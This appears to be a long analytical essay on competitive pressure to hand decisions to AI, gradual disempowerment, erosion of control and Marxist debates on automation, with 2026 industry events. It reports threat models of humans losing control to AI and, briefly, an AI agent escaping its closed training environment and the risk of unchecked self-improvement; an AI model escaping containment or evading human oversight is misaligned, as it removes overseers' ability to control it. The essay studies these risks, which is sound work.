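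### How checking becomes a cost

Suppose two banks lend to small businesses. At both, a model assesses each application and a loan officer spends a day checking the result. Then the first bank stops checking and answers applicants in ten minutes. A café owner whose oven has just broken will go there, and so will many others, so the second bank soon considers doing the same.

The bank's manager works out whether checking the model's loan decisions is worth the money. Suppose a check costs £40, and one check in a hundred catches a mistake that would have cost the bank £3,000. Each check then saves £30 on average, so the bank loses £10 per check. If the model improves until only one check in a thousand catches a mistake, each check saves £3 on average and the bank loses £37. The better the model gets, the harder it is to justify checking it, at least for a bank that counts only its own losses,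 which may not include the harm to a borrower ruined by a mistake.

After ten years without human checks, the loan officers have retired, and the bank's other departments run on software built for thousands of lending decisions an hour. A manager who wanted people to decide again would have to train new staff while the rival bank kept approving loans in ten minutes.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process for a whole economy, which it calls "erosion of control", in which control passes to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". In its account, firms first use AI to write emails and handle routine administration, and later to supervise departments and supply chains too large for any person to follow. They then need more AI to keep pace with the AI they already have. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching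 the systems off would cut off their livelihoods, much as shutting down the power grid would today. Governments cannot take AI out of their armed forces while other countries keep it in theirs.

The second kettle-maker faced the same kind of competitive pressure, but he still ran his firm after he bought the machine. Under erosion of control, competition also puts pressure on firms to hand their management over to AI.

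Hendrycks and his co-authors give a forecast, but its early steps have precedents. *Extinction-level capitalism*, an essay by the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick, retells one from Langdon Winner. A mechanical tomato harvester developed at a Californian university in the 1950s was so expensive that only large growers could buy it, and smaller growers could not compete. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973.

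Butterick also describes a technology company that laid off 40 per cent of its employees in early 2026, citing AI as the reason. Its share price rose nearly 25 per cent. Investors rewarded the cut before anyone could know how well the company would work without those people. Butterick argues that employers have a strong incentive to cut staff before their competitors do, whether or not the benefits of AI are real.

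Competition can also slow delegation down. If the bank's model starts lending to cafés that are about to close, the bank loses money and its manager will want the loan officers back. The pressure to stop checking is strongest where mistakes are rare, appear slowly or mainly harm someone else. A regulator can also reduce this pressure by requiring every bank to check, so that none gains customers by skipping it.

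### Why institutions have served people so far

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI replaced people in this way throughout society. Their hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people would lose influence step by step in the economy, the state and culture. This could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do or an AI system that seeks power, even if every system did just what its user asked.

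Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions provide as much of what people want as they do. One reason is that people steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions have needed people to run them, and so have had to keep enough people alive, trained and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

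| | Why it has needed people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend their wages on what it produces | Firms replace workers, and people's share of income and spending falls |
| Culture | Ideas spread only through people | AI systems also write, select and pass on ideas |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Taxes come from AI profits, and software does much of the work of officials and police |

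#### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent for more than a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to other tasks. AI could take over most mental tasks, including many of the new ones people would otherwise move to.

Employers have reasons besides speed to use AI. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers can handle, whereas a new engineer takes years to train. Employers also have to follow minimum wage and workplace safety rules for people but not for software. And if people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them will train for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

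Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are now, thanks to dividends or state benefits, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions about what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they might struggle to buy food or heat their homes because AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy. Both outcomes require an economy that can keep growing with few workers, which is hard to reconcile with Marx's view that value comes from labour.

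#### Culture

The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have often spread, but an ideology that told its followers to stop eating would soon have died out with them. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises this point. Until now, cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If AI systems can also carry ideas, a culture could do people much more harm without dying out.

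Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of an idea that machines help to spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and companies trained later models on text that included the character. Llama 3.1, another company's model, will adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it was mostly people who spread it, because they found it fascinating. The example shows that a model can pick up a character nobody meant to give it, but it does not yet show that a culture can continue without people.

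#### The state

Butterick notes that the United States government got 48 per cent of its revenue from income taxes in 2023 and another 36 per cent from payroll taxes. The government therefore has a strong interest in people having jobs. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less interest in this. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those funded by oil, which need their citizens less and face less pressure to listen to them. Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, a check that automated weapons might remove.

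The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but oil does not always have this effect. Norway found a large oil field in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably in part because it was already a well-established one. So it is important to strengthen democratic institutions before the money from AI arrives.

#### Why one institution might not rescue another

If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state while it depended less on them. The tax would relieve poverty, but people would need some other way to make sure the state kept paying.

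Companies can also use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Higher profits from AI would give them more to spend on lobbying against the tax. Because firms, governments and ordinary users all have reasons to adopt AI, people cannot count on one institution staying responsive enough to repair the others.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and speeding up democratic procedures. But they expect restrictions on AI to be stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more a company gains by evading it, and countries that adopt such rules may fall behind countries that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz,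 who welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, knows of no good solution either and finds all the known options horrible.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects protest movements, backlashes against them and large differences between countries, any of which could stop or reverse the spread of AI. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

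This is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at length and say that people can still intervene. But they describe the pressures in much more detail than the resistance. The image of the door also has a weakness, because the second kettle-maker could not refuse to go through it without losing his firm. People who want to stay on this side of the door may have to decide together.

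The Factory Acts show that they sometimes can. Workers' meetings helped push Parliament to act, as Jedlička would expect. But Parliament had reason to worry about those workers partly because the mills could not run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI would change that. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. If so, people would resist while employers and governments still needed them.

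In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a blog post responding to the paper, the economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control. Marx might have asked the same question. But even without full control, people have influence they could lose. Nobody controls the overall direction of competition, yet voters and workers have used their influence to win limits on working hours and child labour.

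A reader commenting on a copy of Mowshowitz's essay, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, raised another objection. An AI that accepts correction could work like a part of its user, more like artificial legs than like being carried by someone else, so people with such AI would become more powerful. Another commenter noted that Kulveit and colleagues disagree, though they propose a version of this idea themselves, in which AI delegates represent people's interests and keep up with the speed of events.

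Delegates of this kind might well help. But the problem in the bank example can arise even with an obedient model. The manager stopped checking the model's work because a rival had stopped, and would have had the same reason to stop if the model accepted every correction. A loyal AI negotiator may also have little to offer on behalf of a person whose labour nobody wants.

Most people could lose influence without humanity as a whole losing it, because the owners of AI companies might keep control and become enormously powerful. In the early stages, this seems at least as likely as everyone losing control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes fast. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, although they lost it slowly and many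 of them remained rich.

Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes how people react to the argument. In what he calls a subjective account, he reports that thoughtful people who can discuss other dangers from AI show "surprisingly consistent barriers" to this one. Explaining why people resist an argument does not answer their objections. But the shell game in his title does fit one common reply, that the state will correct the economy. Someone who gives this reply still has to explain what will keep the state responsive to people.

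### Whether capitalism causes the pressure

Marxists trace the pressure to compete to capitalism, while Scott Alexander, in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), blames competition in general. He uses the name Moloch for situations in which everyone gives up something they value to keep up with everyone else, and all end up worse off. Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed children, and the poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for everything he found monstrous in modern civilisation.

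In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out each farm's profit. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

| Farms without a filter | Profit of a farm with a filter | Profit of a farm without one |
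|---|---|---|
| None | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 500 | $200 | $500 |
| All 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer gains $299 by switching off their filter, no matter how many others have done the same, because it saves $300 and adds only $1 of damage to their own farm. If all the farmers reason this way, they end up with nothing.

Alexander finds the same pattern in sweatshops, but also in arms races and the spread of farming, neither of which requires capitalism. He thinks farming left many people worse off than hunting and gathering but let farming societies outcompete their neighbours.

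Postone, by contrast, thought that only capitalism gives history a direction of its own. A medieval lord could enrich himself by demanding more from his peasants or seizing a neighbour's land. A neighbour who found a cheaper way to grow grain seldom ruined him, because he and his peasants lived mainly on what the estate produced. Once nearly everyone has to buy and sell to live, a cheaper method anywhere can threaten the livelihoods of people who have never heard of it.

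Rivalry between states is a good test of these views, because states can compete without buying or selling anything. The Soviet Union had few private owners to enrich, yet it built nuclear weapons and ran a large secret biological weapons programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors explain this rivalry without mentioning profit, arguing that states arm themselves because no higher authority will protect them. Kulveit and colleagues cite similar work by MacInnes and others, which concludes that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory".

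Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk lower. Germany had surrendered before the test, so the Americans were no longer racing the enemy they had feared most.

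Alexander is therefore right that people could hand decisions to AI without capitalism. If one army lets software choose targets in seconds, other armies will come under pressure to do the same, whether or not their countries are capitalist. But the Marxists are right that a market applies this pressure differently. A few governments can sometimes negotiate an arms treaty, and an army may go for decades without fighting, while the two banks lose customers to each other every week. Private investment also pays for much of the AI that governments want.

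So replacing capitalism in one country would not end the race between countries, and a treaty between governments would not stop the banks from dropping their checks. Alexander's remedy was a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end such races. This might save people from competition, but only by putting the AI in charge.

### Racing and restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how tightly competition constrains AI companies. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all argued in writing for regulating the most advanced AI. About two weeks later, employees of the leading companies asked the American government to help build the means to slow development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's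 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that no company could risk slowing down alone. The Staffordshire potters made much the same argument in their 1863 petition.

A company that blames competition for its speed benefits if people believe it. But many of the people who signed the statement were employees, who had less to gain from that excuse. The statement is fairly good evidence that people inside the companies feel compelled by competition, but weaker evidence that the companies could not slow down if they tried.

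The government showed that it could intervene by twice restricting or delaying access to advanced models during the same five weeks that the three company heads published their views. The companies also disagree about what a government should do. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that they are divided over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI widely or from containing it.

#### Agreed limits

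In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost". Yet OpenAI was still among the leading developers two months later. A company can therefore stop for a while on its own, which the second kettle-maker could not have done for long. But a short pause after an accident puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than going slowly for years would.

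The same month, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reports across countries. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure and published OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the figures helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but that shared safety measures are more urgent. Publishing them was a small but real departure from what competition rewards, because it gave rivals useful information.

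On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing a limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

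*People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman's post for OpenAI, also explains why restraint is difficult. It praises commercial competition for driving progress and giving people choice, and says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Altman and Brockman want to keep the competition but limit its effects, as Parliament did with the mills.

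Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's figures on a closely related measure and offered to work on shared ones. He agreed that AI systems should be prevented from improving themselves without human oversight. But he thought that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete set of rules would have to make up for them. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, when it learns from large amounts of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and completing tasks. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

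Kaplan works for a rival company, but the problem is real. Mill owners who could no longer lengthen the working day bought faster machines. A limit on one measure of AI may similarly change how companies compete without slowing them down much.

By 4 December, the two companies had exchanged figures and criticisms but had not agreed on a limit. Their exchange shows that competitors can cooperate at some disadvantage to themselves, but not that they can restrain themselves, because neither has yet had to keep to a limit that a rival might break.

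*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for laws that would require testing and outside evaluators with employee-like access, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Such laws could bind every American developer at once, but they would not bind developers in China.

#### Falling behind China

Hendrycks and colleagues report that some opponents of regulation say any requirement on AI companies would hold back innovation and let China win. This is the hardest argument for supporters of agreed limits to answer, because no legislature can make law for both the United States and China.

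British mill owners also warned, wrongly, of foreign competition. But governments may fear a greater loss than a mill owner's business, because falling behind could mean losing a war. Even an exaggerated fear can create real pressure, because each side responds to what it thinks the other will do. Companies that dislike regulation can also use this fear as an excuse to oppose it. One way to tell whether a company is doing so is to ask if it would accept a rule that also bound Chinese companies.

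*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines such a rule. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train a model. Because the two countries do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them, a check that Altman and Brockman left out.

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want some of the abilities a halt would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They expect governments to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one country dominance. If they are right, states can resist the race without trusting one another, though they risk starting a conflict. No agreement between the two countries had tested either view by early December.

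#### Shareholders and voters

Anthropic has tried to limit pressure from shareholders through the structure of its shares. Blix and Glimmer expect shareholders to replace an executive who earns them too little. If shareholders lack the votes to do so, the executive has more freedom to give up profit for safety. But other pressures remain. The second kettle-maker owned his whole firm and still had to buy the machine, and Anthropic still has to keep its customers and pay for its computers. The share structure also leaves much to the judgement of the people in charge, since shareholders could not overrule them if they chose to race.

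In November 2026, local ballot measures on data centres, which house the computers that run AI, gave voters a more direct way to resist. People can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, so these votes are weak evidence of how many people fear losing control of AI. But they allow the kind of opposition that Jedlička thought the scenario of gradual disempowerment left out.

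A town can refuse a data centre more freely than an AI company can drop out of the race. The town may lose tax revenue and some jobs, but a neighbouring town that accepts the data centre won't put it out of business. One town's refusal has little effect on the race, though, as long as the company can build elsewhere. If enough places refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive for all AI companies, and each will have less reason to fear that its rivals will pull ahead. That would slow AI development, but a bank that already had a good model would still save £37 on every loan it did not check.

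## Whether capital could go on without human workers

When weavers stopped work, the mill owner lost cloth and profit, so they had some power over an economy that otherwise dominated them. If Marx is right that value grows only through labour, capital will always depend on workers, and replacing them all would end it. Economists who start from physical quantities instead can describe an economy that keeps growing without workers.

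### Profit as the wage bill shrinks

Marx calls what an owner spends on machinery and materials constant capital, and what the owner spends on wages variable capital, because only the second part grows in value during production. The profit rate is surplus-value divided by the whole outlay. If surplus-value always equals wages, as it does in the twelve-hour day in Marx's example of a spinning mill, the profit rate equals wages divided by the whole outlay.

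| Machinery and materials | Wages | Surplus-value | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | £20 | £20 | 20% |
| £95 | £5 | £5 | 5% |
| £100 | none | none | 0% |

Owners can delay this fall by paying workers less, but only up to a point. In the second row, labour adds £10 of value and the workers get half of it. Even if they worked for nothing, the surplus could not exceed £10 on an outlay of £95, or about 10.5 per cent.

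The rate of profit can fall while total profit grows. A firm that advances £1,000, of which £50 is wages, earns only 5 per cent, but its £50 of surplus is more than twice what the firm in the first row earns. Nesbitt (2017), in *Marx after Marxism*, quotes Marx insisting on this point in the third volume of *Capital*. According to Nesbitt, Robert Kurz went further than Marx. Kurz thought that automation would eventually shrink total profit as well, and that the world economy had already passed that point.

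All this depends on the claim that a machine cannot add more value than it costs. Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, bases his defense of the claim on competition. If a robot's products sold for more than the robot cost, investors would build more robots until the price of the products fell. Ross then imagines a robot that works ten hours a day, spending four of them maintaining and reproducing itself and the other six making a widget. Because the robot costs nothing to replace, competition drives the price of the widget to zero. The owner has plenty of useful widgets but makes no profit. A monopolist could charge more, but in Ross's view would only be taking profit from other firms.

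### A hundred machines that make a hundred and ten

The Russian mathematical economist Vladimir Dmitriev (1868–1913) reached the opposite conclusion in essays that HET Website's *Vladimir Karpovich Dmitriev* dates to 1898–1902. He imagined an economy in which machines make everything, including more machines, and wrote that "nevertheless an industrial profit may occur" (quoted in Nesbitt).

Suppose that, leaving aside energy and raw materials, 100 machines make 110 machines of the same kind in a year and then wear out. At £50 a machine, the owner uses up £5,000 worth and ends with £5,500 worth. At £2, the figures are £200 and £220. The profit rate is 10 per cent at any steady price, because the same price applies to the machines used up and the machines made. An owner who puts every machine back to work will have about 259 after ten years. The merchant's £100 grew in the same way.

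Now suppose that the machines at first need workers, whose wages cost as much as five machines.

| | Machines used up | Wages, in machines | Machines made | Surplus | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With workers | 100 | 5 | 110 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Without workers | 100 | none | 110 | 10 | 10% |

While there are workers, the surplus equals the wages, and Marx's arithmetic gives the same 4.8 per cent as a count of machines. Once the workers are gone, the profit disappears by Marx's arithmetic but doubles by a count of machines.

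The reason is that Marx measures everything in labour time. The last row of the first table still values the machinery at £100, which makes sense for machines that people built. Once those wear out and machines have built their replacements, the replacements contain no labour, so their value in Marx's sense is zero. The profit rate is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. His measure therefore can't distinguish a growing fully automatic economy from a shrinking one, so it doesn't show that such an economy would stand still.

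Ross's robot raises a similar difficulty. Its owner will give widgets away only if the robot's six spare hours have no better use, but while robots are scarce, it could spend those hours building another robot. The price of widgets would reach zero only when robots were so plentiful that nobody wanted another. Land, metal or electricity would probably run short before then, and their owners would collect the profit.

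Nesbitt objects that Dmitriev assumes without proof that self-replicating machines would sell for more than the cost of their raw materials and energy. Nesbitt prefers the scenario in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where the price of a robot falls from $10,000 to $120 in fifteen years. Falling prices can ruin an owner. Someone who buys 100 machines at £50 each and sells 110 a year later at £25 each has turned £5,000 into £2,750, and may not be able to repay the bank. But there are still ten more machines than before, so the objection points to a financial crisis rather than a physical limit.

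The example has only one product, but economists have extended the method to many. In *Humans, Robots and Values*, Renaud and Cockshott (2016) use John von Neumann's model of an economy in which every industry buys its inputs from the others and all grow at the same pace. The rate of profit then equals the rate of growth. Labour in this model is another product, made from food, clothes and whatever else workers need to survive. Renaud and Cockshott point out that robots can replace the workers without changing the mathematics. The firms would go on trading with one another until they reached the physical limits of the Earth. Or, if the owners preferred, the economy could stop growing and spend its whole surplus on luxuries for them.

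Renaud and Cockshott do not oppose the labour theory of value, and they cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the labour an industry's output requires and what the output sells for. Some of that correlation may only reflect that large industries have both more workers and more sales. They think labour has this importance because people can do almost any task, whereas a horse can only pull, so robots that could also do almost any task would end labour's importance.

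The model shows that the quantities and prices are consistent. It leaves out who owns the machines and why the owners would trade. If one company owned every machine, it could move steel from one plant to another without prices. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* argues that a world where self-replicating robots did all the work would have no surplus-value and so would not be capitalist. That is correct by Marx's definitions, but it would not help people who had no land, machines or wages.

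Workers' power over the economy need not shrink in proportion to their pay. If the hundred machines depended on one irreplaceable repairer, she could stop production even if her wages were tiny, though every other worker would have lost that power long before.

### The Fragment on Machines

Marx considered a highly automated economy in the pages of the *Grundrisse* known as the "Fragment on Machines", which he wrote in February 1858. According to *Marx against Marx*, the title comes from a 1964 Italian translation.

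In *The Fragment on Machines*, Marx describes a worker who no longer shapes the product but stands beside the process as its "watchman and regulator". Output then depends much less on how long people work than on science and technology, which he calls the general intellect. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces the idea to an 1824 book by the socialist William Thompson, who argued that knowledge could become a power hostile to workers once machines had separated it from them. Translation software that draws on the work of millions of translators fits this description well.

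Marx calls capital a "moving contradiction" because it tends to reduce labour time to a minimum while keeping labour time as the only measure of wealth. He argues that when labour is no longer the main source of wealth, labour time must stop being the measure of wealth, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". People would then measure their wealth by their free time.

This argument differs from the one about the profit rate. Marx does not calculate a point at which profit reaches zero, and he denies in the same pages that machinery is an independent source of value. He also expects people to bring about the change, saying that the mass of workers must take possession of their own surplus labour. This expectation is hard to reconcile with the machinery he describes. A worker who watches over a machine can switch it off, but he loses that power once the factory no longer employs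 him, which may be when he has the most reason to use it.

Postone accepts the contradiction but does not share Marx's confidence about how it will end. He thinks labour becomes less and less necessary for making useful things but stays necessary for making value. A firm whose new machine lets five people do the work of ten will more likely dismiss five than halve everyone's hours, for the same reason that no mill could afford to send its weavers home at midday. The dismissed workers still need wages to buy what the machine makes. So the chance to abolish wage labour first appears, in Postone's words, as "the growing superfluity of people".

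Postone connects this with debt and nationalism. If surplus-value has stagnated, as he suggests, lenders are trading in promises of future wealth that production may never supply. The tendency of people who lose their work to blame immigrants does not depend on his theory of value, so it could also appear in Dmitriev's economy. But his claim that capital cannot do without labour would be false there, and people who became superfluous could no longer take comfort in the idea that the system was undermining itself by discarding them.

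Nesbitt accepts the contradiction but thinks that Postone and most other Marxists still put people too much at the centre. He separates a "humanist" dialectic, the recurring struggle between owners and workers over pay and hours, from a "posthuman" one between people and machines. The struggle over pay can go back and forth for ever, but automation moves in one direction. Workers' victories can even speed it up, as the Factory Acts did. Eventually, labour's contribution to surplus-value becomes too small to matter and the creation of value collapses.

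The distinction is useful even for someone who rejects the forecast, because a union can sometimes reverse a wage cut but seldom wins back a trade that a machine has taken over. The forecast is hard to test. Nesbitt says that more and more people may go on working while contributing less and less surplus-value, and he allows that the collapse might still be a decade or two away. Since nobody records surplus-value directly, rising employment and healthy profits would not count against him. He also wants a concept of value that does not centre on human beings, yet still denies that machines create value, and he leaves reconciling these positions to later work.

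### Whether AI could count as labour

Marx's theory could also avoid this problem by counting some machines as workers. In Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), Ian Wright argues that creating value requires "causal powers" that only human beings have. Ross takes these to be powers of invention and adaptation, and objects that Wright would have to accept that a machine creates value once it became inventive enough. Cosmonaut's *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (2023) also considers an artificial universal machine that would require changes to Marx's theory and to socialist strategy.

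Ross's own test of what counts as labour is social. A wage worker sells labour-power for money, while a machine is itself a commodity that someone buys. For the same reason, he says, a slave produces no surplus-value, however inventive the slave may be. By this test, an AI system that a company owns could never count as labour, whatever it could do. But an AI system that owned itself and had to sell its services to pay for its electricity would seem to pass.

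The test is tidy, but it is a strange explanation of profit. Slave-grown cotton sold in Liverpool for the same price as cotton of the same quality grown by wage labourers, and both kinds of grower could get rich. If the slaves' work contributed to the planter's gain, it is hard to see why an owned machine's work could not contribute in the same way. Ross can reply that "surplus-value" means only the gain from wage labour. But then the question is partly one of definition, and the machine's owner has no reason to care whether the gain counts as surplus-value.

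In their book *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff take seriously the possibility that capital could go on without human workers. Kjøsen had earlier held the orthodox view. Socialist Studies cites a previous paper of his for the claim that even sophisticated robots are "dead labour", the stored-up result of past work. Khreiche writes in *Book Review* that the book's chapter "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labor" considers AI whose general abilities match or exceed a person's, alongside a human species that has become surplus. According to the synopsis on Powell's page for the book, only a communist revolution could prevent AI from either making humanity obsolete or turning people into technologically altered beings who go on working for a wage.

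That last claim is much stronger than the argument about labour can support. An economy could in principle run without workers and still provide former workers with an income, if they kept enough political power to insist on it. The book's refusal to treat dependence on human labour as a guarantee is better supported. *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology* (Lohmann, 2026), by contrast, dismisses as propaganda the idea that building ever larger systems might lead to general AI, and stresses the unpaid work, energy and water that AI consumes. Lohmann is right that AI today rests on a great deal of human work, but this doesn't show that it always must.

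Machines could also take the capitalist's role in Marx's account. Renaud and Cockshott note that Marx compared capitalists to actors wearing a mask, and they argue that a computer can wear it too. Trading programs already make contracts that they calculate will be profitable. The law treats companies as persons, so a company whose software made every decision could still own property, buy things and sue. But people would have written the law that allowed this, and they could repeal it as long as they controlled the courts and the police.

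### Camatte and Land on capital's escape

The French Marxist Jacques Camatte (1935–2025) thought that capital had already escaped human control. In *The Wandering of Humanity* (1973), he writes that capital in the era of its full domination "has run away", as the cyberneticians put it. He also thought it was no longer bound by the law of value, the rule that labour time governs exchange. In his view, prices had become mere signs, and the working class had dissolved into a population of wage earners and consumers whom capital had domesticated.

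Camatte saw three possible futures, apart from the destruction of humanity. People might become accessories of an automated system. They might change into a perfectly programmable species, which would make the automated system unnecessary. Or capital might grant their every desire, but enjoyment would always lie in the future. He also imagined a despotism in which goods were free but each person's ration depended on the activity required of them, and he thought people living under it would wish they had money again. That example is relevant to the hope that a state income will make up for lost wages, because the state could attach conditions about how people live, while a wage carries none once it is paid.

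Camatte argues that capital escapes human control but still has to call on people's activity and praise their creativity to continue. His account therefore gives little support to the idea of an economy without people, but a good deal to the idea that people could keep an economy going without steering it. He also asks how people can rebel if capital destroys them as thoroughly as Marx says. He answers that they must struggle against their own domestication, and he rejects the conclusion that it is too late.

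Nick Land, a British philosopher, tells a similar story and welcomes it. He helped to found accelerationism, a movement that began from the idea that the way to get past capitalism is to speed it up. In an essay in Obsolete Capitalism's *(Nick Land in Bolivia, circa 1997)* (2017), he writes that capital "revolutionizes itself more thoroughly" than any revolution from outside could. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, whom Sam Popowich quotes in New Proposals (2021), sum up Land's version as "capital's emancipation from the human".

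Land expects people to see this as a problem and say that something must be done. In the closing lines of the essay, which Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) reproduces, he says that accelerationism in its colder forms "tends to laugh". His approval does not follow from his forecast, since someone could agree with him about where capital is heading and conclude, with Camatte, that people should resist it.

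He also gives too little support for the forecast there. Firms keep replacing one technology with another, which shows that capitalism changes quickly but not that it could do without people. Dmitriev's hundred machines are a better argument that it could, though they don't show whether anyone will build such machines.

### What the American figures settle

In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the United States, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's national accounts. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that the year was on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues give a share of about 60 per cent in their account of gradual disempowerment, but they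 use a different measure, so the two figures do not show a fall of ten points.

The half of income that does not go to employees includes the wear of machinery, which Marx counts as constant capital, as well as taxes on production and the earnings of people who work for themselves. An employees' share of 49.6 per cent therefore does not mean that surplus equals wages. A lower share does not mean that firms need less labour either, because it can fall without machines replacing anyone if employees work the same hours and their employers raise prices faster than pay.

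Productivity figures are only slightly more informative about machines. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour had risen 2.1 per cent in a year, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years. At that pace, output per hour would take about 33 years to double, and the economy would then still need half as many hours to produce the same output. A sudden advance in AI could change the pace, and a new technology can take years to show up in such figures.

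Neither number settles the disagreement between Marx and Dmitriev about what would happen if wages disappeared altogether. Both are also poor measures of workers' hold over the economy. Measuring that would require finding out which kinds of production would stop if the current workers stayed at home, and how long firms would need to replace them.
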